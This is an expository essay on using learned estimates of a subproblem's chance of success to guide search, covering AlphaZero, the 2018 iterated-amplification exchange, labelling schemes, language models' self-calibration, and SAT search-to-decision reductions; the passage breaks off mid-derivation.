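# Predicting Whether a Subproblem Can Be Solved, as a General Guide to Search

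## Search, heuristics and the proposal to ask how likely a branch is to succeed

In computer science, search means looking for something that meets a stated condition by building candidates piece by piece and testing them. The target may be a route between two cities, a program that passes a set of tests, a proof of a theorem or a winning line of play in chess. Search is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence, and it needs only a way to extend an unfinished candidate and a way to recognise a finished one that works. The number of candidates usually grows so fast with the length of the solution that no computer could test them all, so a search program has to choose what to work on next.

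Programmers have mostly relied on knowledge about the problem at hand to decide which branch a program should explore next. A route planner prefers roads that lead towards the destination, and a chess program prefers positions where it is ahead in pieces. Neither rule helps with finding proofs. An alternative is to learn to predict how likely an unfinished candidate is to lead to a finished one, which makes sense in every domain. If that prediction were good enough, a program might not need the special rules.

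### Search trees and their growth

In a simple search problem, a checker accepts one of the strings of 20 binary digits, and the task is to find that string. The checker is a program that decides without error whether a complete solution is correct. The search can start from an empty string and add one digit at a time. The possibilities form a tree. The empty string is the root, each incomplete string has two branches below it (add a 0 or add a 1), and the complete strings are the leaves. Every string above the leaves, such as 0110, is a partial solution, and completing it is a subproblem.

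The number of branches at each point is the branching factor, and the number of steps from root to leaf is the depth. A tree with branching factor b and depth d has b^d leaves. The tree for the 20-digit strings has 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves, and a computer that checks a million strings a second can check them all in about a second. Forty digits would take the same machine nearly 13 days, and 60 digits more than 36,000 years. In chess, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are more than a million possible lines of play after four moves, two by each side.

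Faster hardware lets a program search only a few levels deeper in full. *Rational partial state-graph search* describes the usual compromise, which is to still treat the problem as a graph of states and steps but search only part of it. The program must then decide which part to search.

### Heuristics, policies and value functions

A heuristic is a rule that helps a program choose which branches to explore. Some heuristics order the branches so that the program tries the promising ones first. Others prune, which means discarding a branch without examining it. Pruning is riskier because a bad rule can discard the solution, whereas a bad ordering slows the search.

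A heuristic is domain-specific when it rests on knowledge of one kind of problem. In the sliding-tile puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one gap, a standard heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its proper place. Chess programs long counted a queen as worth about nine pawns. People worked out these rules by thinking about each game, and someone has to do that work again for each new domain.

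A program can learn such guidance from data in two general forms, a policy or a value function. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next step. For example, from 0110 it might add a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1. A value function takes a partial solution and returns a number for how good it is. In simple cases the two are nearly interchangeable, but a policy only compares the branches at one point. Its probabilities add up to one even at a dead end, where every continuation fails, so they don't indicate that the program should try elsewhere. A value function rates partial solutions from distant parts of the tree on the same scale. The success estimate discussed here is a value function whose output is the estimated probability that the subproblem will be solved.

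### From best-first search to AlphaZero

Search algorithms differ in how they use these numbers. Best-first search keeps a list of the partial solutions it has generated but not yet extended. It extends the one with the best score, then scores the results and adds them to the list. It never discards a partial solution without extending it, so on a finite tree it eventually finds a solution if there is one, though the list can outgrow the computer's memory.

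A* is a best-first search for lowest-cost paths. It scores a state n by f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of getting to n from the start and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the first complete path A* takes off its list has the lowest possible cost. Straight-line distance works as h for road maps because no road is shorter than a straight line.

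Beam search gives up such guarantees to save memory. It searches the tree level by level and keeps only the k best partial solutions at each level, so it loses any solution that looks poor early on.

Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree by repeated sampling. Each round starts at the root and works downwards, choosing branches that have done well so far or have had few visits. At the bottom it adds a new point to the tree, evaluates it, and averages the result into every point along the path. Early versions evaluated a point by a rollout, in which the program played the game to the end with quick, partly random moves and recorded who won. The average over many rollouts is a crude estimate of the chance of success, and the program can compute it without any prior learning.

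Learned estimates became well known through the game of Go. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* follows Go programs from GnuGo, which relied on hand-written rules, to programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which reached about the 90th percentile of casual human players. Programmers were already replacing the hand-written rules inside the rollouts with statistically learned ones. Neural networks trained to pick moves later reached roughly the 98th percentile of human players without any search.

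DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined learning with search. Its Monte Carlo tree search used a policy network, trained first on the moves of human experts, to choose which moves to explore. It evaluated positions using rollouts and a value network that predicted the winner. Its successor, AlphaZero, used neither human games nor rollouts. It started with only the rules and learned by playing itself, using the same algorithm for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

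AlphaZero's rule for choosing a move during search shows how the two predictions share the work. From any position the search follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far below move a, P(a) is the probability the policy assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The policy term dominates early on. As visits to a move increase, its policy term shrinks and the value estimate takes over. Training teaches the policy to imitate the moves the search favored and the value function to predict who won, and the next round of search uses both.

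AlphaZero is the best-known precedent for replacing domain-specific heuristics with learned predictions, and a strong one, because programmers had spent decades tuning chess evaluation functions by hand. However, AlphaZero relied on a policy as well as a value function, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### The 2018 exchange

The proposal to ask a general question about branches came up in a discussion of iterated amplification, a method that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put forward for training systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It begins with a model that can handle small problems. In the amplification step, many copies of the model work together on a larger problem, each on one piece. In the distillation step, a new model learns to reproduce the group's answers quickly. Copies of the new model can then take on something larger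 still. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. The paper notes that the method is similar to Expert Iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, except that amplification uses no external reward such as the result of a game. In search, the idea is that small searches train a model that guides larger ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports experiments only on toy algorithmic tasks, so at the time the case for the method rested mostly on argument.

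In *Prize for probable problems* (March 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, brought up creative insight. People sometimes think about a problem for months before the answer comes to them. Dai guessed that the underlying process is a search guided by heuristics that the thinker has built up and cannot inspect. If nobody can say what the heuristics are, it is hard to see how anyone could break the task into pieces and hand them out.

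Christiano answered that amplification could carry out the search itself. Dai objected that this would be exponentially slow. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which also has an exponentially large tree to search. It explores a small part of the tree, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses the model at the edge of the next search, so that search in effect reaches deeper.

William Saunders, who posted as William_S and later worked on OpenAI's alignment team, described the steps for binary strings. The first step is to search all 2^d strings of some modest length d. The second is to train a model on the results until it can solve problems of that length faster, for instance by learning which parts of the tree to skip. The third is to use the model to search longer strings with less than the full exponential amount of computation, then train it again and repeat the process.

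Dai did not see how the second round would take less computation, and gave a small example to show why. Given an input t, the task is to find an answer s such that F(s, t) = 1, where F is a fixed condition. Suppose that the model, trained on answers up to length d, has learned one regularity: the first bit of s is nearly always the parity of t (0 if t contains an even number of 1s, 1 if odd). Now the task is to find an answer of length d + 1. The copy of the model in charge assigns one copy to find an answer that starts with 0 and another to find an answer that starts with 1. The parity rule does not help with the d bits that each copy still has to find, so each search takes 2^d steps and the two together take 2^(d+1), as many as without the training.

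The rule in this example is still true at the greater length, but it is relevant to only one decision, which half to search, and the copy in charge made that decision without using it. The model could apply what it had learned only to finding short answers. In Dai's framing, the copy has no introspective access to the heuristic, so it cannot state it or pass it on.

Saunders replied that the model should learn to answer a second kind of query: "How likely is the search on [partial solution] to return a complete solution?" The copy in charge asks this about every branch before searching any of them. The answer might be 0.9 for strings starting with 0 and 0.1 for strings starting with 1. The program tries the likelier half first. Nobody has to extract the parity rule or even know that it exists, because the two probabilities already reflect it. Saunders compared this to a value network in tree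 search, and noted that it improves the average running time but not the worst case.

As an answer to Dai's example this seems right to me only on one condition, which the example happens to meet.

The model trained on lengths up to d has to give sensible odds at length d + 1. The parity rule carries over because it depends only on the input and the first bit. A regularity that changed with the length of the answer would not carry over so easily. Saunders suggested looking for concrete cases where heuristics fail to generalise from small problems to large ones.

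Dai also asked about other kinds of heuristics, such as an arbitrary algorithm that produces a list of guesses. Saunders did not claim that the one query would capture everything, but he argued that amplification needs only enough usable heuristics to keep deepening the search each round. He compared this to the first version of AlphaGo's move predictor, which had learned only some of what the experts knew and still guided the search well. He wrote that variations on the query "might get us pretty far", but he was not sure that this fixed the problem entirely.

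The 2018 query concerns unfinished answers, which a checker cannot yet test. A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, Saunders (William_S, 2019) considered a system that samples whole answers and scores each by asking "How good is answer X to Y?" Scoring whole answers is easy where a reliable checker exists.

### The parity case in numbers

Suppose that in Dai's example the answer has 20 bits, exactly one string is correct, and the parity rule holds 90% of the time, with every string in a given half equally likely. An unguided search checks half the strings on average, about 524,000.

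With the rule, the program searches the favoured half first. The answer is there nine times in ten, and the program finds it after checking a quarter of all strings on average. Otherwise, the program checks the whole favoured half and then, on average, half of the other, which comes to three quarters of all strings. The expected share is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, or about 315,000 strings. In the worst case, the program still checks all 1,048,576.

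This saves 40%, but the search remains exponential. A better parity rule would hardly help. Even a perfect one would reduce the average only to a quarter, because advice about one bit can save at most one level of the tree.

Suppose the model could predict each bit with 90% reliability and its errors were independent. The simplest way to use these predictions is a single greedy descent, which takes the likelier branch at each of the 20 levels and checks the one string it reaches. All 20 predictions must be right, which has probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 40 bits, the probability falls below 2%.

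A program that keeps its alternatives finds the answer far more often. After the greedy string fails, it can try the others in order of decreasing probability, starting with the 20 strings that depart from the predictions in one place, then the 190 that depart in two, and so on. The first 211 strings, counting the greedy one, contain the answer 68% of the time, and the first 6,196 contain it 96% of the time.

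| Guidance | Average number of strings checked |
|---|---|
| None | 524,000 |
| First bit, 90% reliable | 315,000 |
| First bit, always right | 262,000 |
| Every bit, 90% reliable, best-first order | 1,600 |

These figures leave out the computation needed to make the predictions, and they assume that the model's 90% predictions are right 90% of the time. They do show that an estimate must stay informative most of the way down the tree to change how fast the search grows. An estimate that is informative only near the root reduces the search by a constant factor.

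### The argument for a single estimate

Saunders claimed only that the query would help, perhaps a good deal. The more ambitious claim that a learned success estimate can replace domain-specific heuristics depends on five premises.

1. A perfect estimate makes search easy. If the program could always tell which branches contain a solution, it would walk straight down to one, making 20 choices in the example where a blind search may need a million checks.
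2. Whatever useful information other heuristics carry shows up in the estimate. A rule about parity, or about queens and pawns, is useful because it bears on which branches succeed, so a program with the right odds has no further need of the rule.
3. A model can learn the estimate from the search's own results. Each search leaves behind partial solutions that led to an answer and others that did not, and these can serve as training examples without any expert to label them.
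4. Search tolerates errors in the estimate. A wrong number sends the program down a poor branch for a while, but the better branch is still on the list.
5. Success probability is the right thing to rank by, so the program should always work next on the branch most likely to succeed.

If all five hold, a search program can dispense with domain-specific heuristics and learn this one estimate in their place.

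## What exactly is predicted, and how the prediction is learned

The first premise of that argument is about which branches contain a solution, while Saunders's query is about whether a search will find one. The two differ when a solution exists but the search misses it. Other quantities are also called the "chance of success", and which one a model learns to predict depends on the labels in its training data.

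### Five quantities with one name

Suppose the first 16 digits of a 20-digit string are in place, and the checker accepts only one ending for the last four, 1110. At every step, a policy adds a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1. A solver built on this policy checks endings from most to least probable under the policy, breaks ties at random, and can make at most three checks. An observer who cannot see the answer knows only that 30% of prefixes like this one have an accepted ending.

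| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether any completion passes the checker | Yes |
| Credence | The probability that a reasoner with limited information gives to existence | 0.3 |
| Policy success | The chance that one rollout of a fixed policy completes the state | 0.07 |
| Solver success | The chance that a given solver completes the state within its budget | 0.5 |
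| Cost-to-go | The expected work left, or the length of the remaining solution | 3.5 checks, or 4 digits |

A rollout succeeds only if the policy draws 1, 1, 1 and then 0, which has probability 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07. The solver first checks 1111, which fails, and then checks the four endings with a single 0. The right one is equally likely to come second, third, fourth or fifth, so the solver never succeeds with a budget of one check, succeeds half the time with three, and always succeeds with five. Without a limit, it needs 3.5 checks on average.

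The quantities can also rank two states differently, and the ranking matters more to a search than the values. For example, a second prefix might have 12 digits to go, with twelve 1s as the only accepted ending. Its policy success is 0.9¹², or 0.28, four times that of the first prefix, and the solver finds the answer on its first check. But it is three times as far from finished as the first prefix when measured by remaining length.

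For proof search, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, give exact definitions of existence and success within a budget. A state x contains the goals still to be proved. At each step the prover proposes a move, and a verifier checks it and returns the next state, always the same one for the same move. Prov_B(x) is 1 if some sequence of at most B verifier calls leads from x to a finished proof, and 0 otherwise. For a prover that follows policy π, let T be the number of calls until no goals remain. Then

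V_B^π(x) = P(T ≤ B), starting from x and following π

V_B^*(x) = the highest value of V_B^π(x) over all policies π

Their result is that V_B^*(x) = Prov_B(x), as long as the description of the state includes everything that affects later steps. If a proof of at most B steps exists, the policy that plays exactly those steps is certain to succeed, and if none exists, every policy fails. The optimal value is therefore always 0 or 1. In the string example, counting one call per digit, V_4^* is 1 and V_3^* is 0, while V_4^π is 0.07.

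A success probability such as 0.7 must therefore come from an imperfect or random policy, or from an estimator that cannot distinguish some provable states from unprovable ones, rather than from the mathematics of the problem. Sonoda and colleagues average V_B^π over the problems a prover receives and call the result statistical provability. For the best possible policy, this average is the share of those problems that have a proof within the budget.

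Saunders's query is about how likely the solver is to succeed, but the first premise is about whether a solution exists. If the solver is bad at finishing the only branch that contains a solution, an accurate answer to the query can be close to zero for that branch.

### The label decides the quantity

Suppose that a model states a confidence c and the outcome Y turns out to be 1 (success) or 0 (failure). One standard training reward is 1 − (c − Y)². Its average value, as Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, sets out, is

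1 − Var(Y) − (c − p)²

where p is the probability of success given what the model can see, and Var(Y) is the part of the outcome that it cannot foresee. Only the last term depends on c, so the best answer is c = p. A well-trained model thus reports how often states that look like this one received a positive label. If the labels record existence, its output is a credence. If they record rollouts, its output is an average policy success.

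The easiest labels to collect come from searches the program has already run. States on the path to a solution count as successes, and states where the search stopped without finding one count as failures. Each label records the result of one solver with one budget, so a model trained on these labels learns to predict whether the solver will succeed within its budget.

Repeated rollouts measure policy success more directly. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used them on school and competition mathematics. It cut solutions off after each step, had a language model finish each one eight times, and compared the final answers with the known answer. A step's "soft" label is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any attempt does. The soft label estimates policy success, while the hard label is closer to measuring whether a solution exists,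 though it misses solutions that the policy seldom finds. In the string example, all eight rollouts would fail 55% of the time, giving a state that has a solution a hard label of 0.

Hard labels can also be too generous. When Wang and colleagues compared them with human judgements of 160 steps, labels based on four attempts agreed with the humans 86% of the time, and using more attempts reduced the agreement. Wang and colleagues suspected false positives, where a wrong step still led to a right answer. Whether such a label is an error depends on what it is used for. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish judging whether a step is correct from predicting whether it will lead to the right answer. A search guided by a final-answer checker needs the prediction, so a model that is poor at spotting errors may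 still be a good guide.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute and give noisy estimates. Eight attempts for each step of a ten-step solution make 80 in all. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that contains the error, and so on. This works best if attempts almost always succeed up to some step and almost always fail after it. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found many states that fit neither description. Of 148 states from which one to three of four attempts had succeeded, 55 were still in between after eight attempts, with three to five successes. Four attempts are also a small sample. From a state with a true success rate of 50%, at least three of the four succeed 31% of the time.

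A program can avoid finishing every rollout by bootstrapping, which means labelling a state using the model's own estimates for the states one step later. The way it combines those estimates determines which quantity the model learns to predict. In the string example, adding a 1 leads to a state with policy success 0.081, and adding a 0 leads to a dead end. Weighting these two values by the policy's probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.081 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.073, the current state's policy success. Taking the larger of the two existence values, 1 and 0, gives 1, the current state's existence value. In practice, the values for the later states are estimates, so their errors pass into the labels, and taking the maximum favours whichever branch the model has overestimated most.

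The theory in Sonoda and colleagues assumes labels whose average equals the optimal value, which is 1 if a state is provable and 0 otherwise. A success-or-failure label can meet this condition only if rollouts from provable states never fail. They describe the assumption as idealised, and real rollouts fall well short of it. Rollouts from an ordinary policy give unbiased estimates of how often that policy succeeds, but they underestimate the optimal value.

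Pairwise comparisons require less information, since each label records only which of two states is better. The usual model sets the probability that x beats y to a function of the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the scores rank the states but don't give the probability that a given state can be solved. A ranking is enough for best-first search, which only has to pick the next state to explore, but a program can't use it to decide when to give up.

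Hathidara compared a reward based only on order with the squared-error reward, using a language model's recorded attempts to buy items in a simulated online shop. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher score than a step from a failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The order-based reward reached 0.845 and squared error 0.864, a difference within the margin of error. The exact form of the reward seems to matter little, at least for ranking.

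### Asking a language model

A language model can also give an estimate without any training on search results. The program describes the partial solution and asks the model how promising it is. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) tests this on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each operation, the model rates whether the remaining numbers can make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", so the search can drop partial solutions rated "impossible".

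*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) prints a version of the rating prompt with worked examples for the model to imitate. The numbers 4, 4 and 10 are rated "confident", because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The example for 5, 7 and 8 shows two calculations, which give 20 and 21, then a comment that the numbers are within a reasonable range and the rating "likely". That may be a fair estimate after two attempts, but no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24, so the branch cannot lead to a solution.

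More recent systems put similar questions to a model. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) guides its search by the model's judgement of how likely each partial solution is to succeed. It reports 81% accuracy on the Game of 24, using fewer tokens (the word-sized pieces in which language models process text) than Tree of Thoughts. The search algorithm is different too, so the result does not measure the quality of the estimates alone. In *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model checks whether its own proof step has left a goal that is harder or impossible to prove. The questions in both systems do not specify a solver or a budget, so it is unclear which quantity the model's answer estimates.

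Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined two probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before proposing any answer, to answering the question correctly. A search with a reliable checker has little use for P(True). P(IK) estimates the policy's success rate at the root of the search tree, since they measured its true value as the fraction of sampled answers that were correct.

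"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training models to predict P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training. Of two models with roughly equal ability, each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. The models had apparently learned something about their own abilities as well as about how hard the questions were.

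### How well models predict their own success

A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each bin. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the predicted probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a predictor that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

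A well-calibrated estimate can still be useless for search. A model that gives every branch the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help choose which branch to try. A model can also rank the branches correctly despite bad calibration, for example if it doubles every small probability.

In recent tests, models were mostly overconfident but better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from the rest. In a second experiment, models chose whether to accept each of nine jobs in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing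 one for each failure. The researchers picked the jobs so that each model could do half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted they would succeed more than half the time.

Their third experiment is closest to search. Ten models worked on real software problems and estimated their chance of finishing successfully after each use of a tool. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the work went on. Only four of the ten ranked tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

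*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same overconfidence in newer models on tasks that require typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. Their Brier scores were between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times.

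How well a model's self-assessment predicts success depends on the question it is asked. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated a task on several scales, and their ratings of the effort it would take predicted success better than their stated confidence did. Effort is closer to cost-to-go than to probability, so a search program might benefit from asking how much work is left. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models' ratings of their own skill at a kind of task were a comparatively unreliable guide.

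Another method predicts success from the model's internal activations before it answers, rather than by asking it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear predictor's output correlated with GPT-OSS-20B's success rate at 0.58 when the model reasoned little and at 0.40 when it reasoned at length. A plausible explanation is that when the model reasons at length, more of the outcome depends on work it has not yet done. If so, the success of stronger solvers may be harder to predict from the starting state.

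Training on outcomes improves calibration considerably. Hathidara had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each household task in a text-based simulator six times, and rewarded it at every step for confidence that matched the final result. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

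However, the model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task did not detectably improve, though it did improve early on in a second environment, a set of text adventure games.

Bulut explains why the usual scores hide this problem. If λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

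AUROC overall = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Many studies use one attempt per problem, so λ is zero, and a predictor can score highly just by recognising hard problems. Bulut rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after only four tokens of reasoning. The method scored 0.849 overall, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

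This matters because a search program chooses among branches of one problem. But two attempts at an answer have hardly begun to differ after four tokens, whereas two branches of a search tree can differ as much as two separate problems. In the Game of 24, a player who starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13 can subtract 9 from 13, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or add 4 and 9, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Only the first set can make 24. An ability to recognise hard problems should help with that choice, but less when the branches are nearly identical.

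### What a search's own results leave out

The third premise was that a model can learn the estimate from the search's own results. This is nearly true by definition when the model estimates whether the solver will succeed, as long as the solver sometimes does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to estimating whether a solution exists, because a search can run out of budget before finding one.

Such failures can be misleading. Bulut tested two small models on competition mathematics problems with increasing token budgets, excluding the problems that each model solved almost immediately. Ministral-3 3B solved none of the remaining problems within 1,024 tokens, 19% within 2,048, 45% within 4,096 and 79% within 8,192. A program that recorded its failures at 1,024 tokens as unsolvable problems would therefore be wrong about nearly four in five of them. Gemma-4 E4B solved between 10% and 12% at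 every budget.

The bias is also uneven, because long completions are more likely to exceed the budget. A model trained on the results will therefore tend to underrate branches that need more work. Training can then reinforce these errors, because a branch with a low estimate gets little search time, fails for lack of it, and becomes another negative example.

Part of the remedy is to record the budget with each failure. "Not solved within 1,024 tokens" is true even if the problem is solvable, and a model that takes the budget as an input can learn how the odds of success change with the budget. A failure proves that no solution exists only when the search has covered everything below the state.

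Labels also go out of date when the solver improves. Wang and colleagues used their scoring model to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test. Its picks were right 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for the most common answer. They then used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. With the improved model, the scorer's picks did worse than the most common answer, at 41.1% against 42.3%. They concluded that the scorer was too weak to supervise the stronger model. Its scores still helped when the two methods were combined, which gave 43.5%.

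Existence labels stay correct when the model changes, because a solvable state stays solvable. Policy success and solver success change with the model, so *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures a separate target for each model it tests. A program that keeps improving its solver therefore has to keep collecting new labels, or at least adjust the old ones.

Another difficulty is that hard problems, where search most needs guidance, provide the fewest successes to learn from, and sometimes none. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, six attempts all fail 94% of the time, and 32 attempts all fail 72% of the time. In tests by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts on 44% of the tasks in the harder of two benchmarks. When every attempt fails, a model can learn that the task is hard, but not which branch was the most promising.

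### From small problems to larger ones

Saunders's procedure deals with the shortage of successes by starting with problems small enough to search completely. These searches provide some successes, and when one fails, it proves that the problem can't be solved. The model must then give useful estimates for problems slightly larger than any it has seen.

Ranking may carry over to longer solutions better than calibration does. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 steps right, as in the earlier 20-bit example, but a 35% chance of getting ten right. A model trained only on solutions of up to ten steps has no examples of promising branches with odds as low as 12%, so its probabilities may be too high even if it still ranks the better branch first.

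Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they changed the subject matter. A model trained to predict its success on trivia questions could partly predict which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suvarna and colleagues found a milder version of this when they increased the difficulty. On the harder benchmark, all three models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did, so overconfidence grew by two or three points.

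Zhang and colleagues report more worrying results. They trained one scoring model on labels from rollouts and another on human judgements of individual steps, then tested how well each found the first error in a solution. On grade-school problems, the rollout-trained model scored 77.0 out of 100 and the other scored 68.2. On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained model scored only 17.9, while the other scored 50.7. This is only indirect evidence about search, because finding errors is a different task from predicting success, but it does show that testing a scoring model only on easy problems can miss a large drop in performance on hard ones.

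Wang and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They used a scorer trained on their rollout labels to choose among a model's solutions to a Hungarian national school examination that the scorer had not seen in training. The chosen solutions earned more marks than the unaided model's, and nine more marks out of 100 than those chosen by a scorer trained only on final outcomes. The test was small, with 33 questions.

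There is no general theoretical guarantee. The one that Sonoda and colleagues prove covers only the kinds of state that appear in the training data, and no longer holds if a new prover reaches other kinds. Larger problems may contain new kinds of state, or the same kinds in longer chains, and the second case is much more favourable.

The experiments also test larger jumps than Saunders proposed. Going from grade-school sums to olympiad problems changes the required ideas as well as the length of the solution, whereas going from strings of length d to length d + 1 changes much less, and retraining after each increase can correct the probabilities before the next one. This approach is weak when a problem requires a new idea above a certain size. If the solver finds no solutions at that size, retraining has no successes from which to learn the new idea.

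## What a perfect estimate would give, and what it would cost

The first premise of the argument for a single estimate was that a perfect one makes search easy. The standard test case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, where the task is to find true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Programmers usually write the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a few variables joined by "or", some with "not" in front. A program can test any one assignment of values quickly, but n variables have 2^n assignments.

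### One question per variable

Suppose a program can query an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a formula has a solution but doesn't reveal the solution. The program first queries the oracle about the whole formula. If a solution exists, the program sets the first variable to true, simplifies the formula and queries the oracle about what is left. If that still has a solution, the program keeps the value. Otherwise it sets the variable to false without another query, because the formula has a solution and true has been ruled out. The program repeats this for each remaining variable. It makes one query for the whole formula and at most one for each of the n variables, so it needs at most n + 1 queries.

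Here is a formula with three variables:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c) and (not b or c)

| Question | What is left of the formula | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | All four clauses | Yes | Go on |
| Is there one with a true? | c and (not c) and (not b or c) | No | a is false |
| With a false and b true? | c | Yes | b is true |
| With a false, b true and c true? | Nothing | Yes | c is true |

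Asking four questions is hardly better than trying all eight assignments. With 100 variables, though, 101 questions replace a search through about 10^30 assignments.

This procedure is a search-to-decision reduction, since it finds a solution through a series of yes-or-no decisions. It works because fixing a variable leaves a smaller SAT formula, which the oracle can also decide. This property is called downward self-reducibility, and *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) describes it as a central tool for such reductions across many problems.

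Even with an oracle, some work remains. Each question depends on the last answer, so extra processors don't obviously help. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, answered their title's question with a yes for ordinary step-by-step computation, but found the answer much less clear for fast parallel computation. The program also has to write out about n questions, each nearly as long as the formula. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar gave evidence that nobody can trim this to a time roughly proportional to the formula's length. If someone could, every problem in NP would have an algorithm far faster than experts expect. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check efficiently, and "efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

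The main difficulty is computing the oracle's answers. A program that did this efficiently would also solve SAT efficiently. That would prove P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. The first premise is true, but for SAT a perfect estimate is about as hard to compute as a solution.

### Questions about branches and questions about whole problems

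The premise also needs an oracle that can answer questions about branches. An oracle for SAT can do this, because a branch of a SAT problem is another SAT problem, but oracles for other problems may not be able to. Under an unproved but natural assumption about very long computations, *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1991) constructs a problem in NP for which an oracle that only decides whether a solution exists does not make finding one efficient. This is consistent with the first premise, because an oracle that could also decide whether any solution begins with a given string would let a search build a solution digit by digit for any problem.

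Factoring illustrates the difference. Programs can quickly determine that a number is composite, even an enormous one, but that gives no clue about where its factors are. Asking whether it has a factor in part of the range is far more useful. For example, 7,614,829 is composite, so it has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, about 2,759. The first question could be whether it has a factor between 2 and 1,380. Halving the range with each question finds the smallest factor, 271, after at most 12 questions.

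A model trained only to recognise solvable problems would learn nothing from composite numbers alone, because every one would be labelled solvable. Its training data has to include partial solutions, some of which are dead ends.

### Heuristics that produce a list of guesses

The second premise was that the estimate reflects any useful information other heuristics carry. The hardest case for this premise in the 2018 exchange was Dai's algorithm for producing a list of guesses, here called G. It ranks complete answers but gives no score to partial ones. Saunders did not claim that his query would capture everything in the algorithm, but he could have claimed that it would capture all the information.

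Suppose G produces M guesses and guess i is right with probability w_i. For any partial string p, the probability that the answer begins with p is

P(p) = the sum of w_i over all the guesses that begin with p

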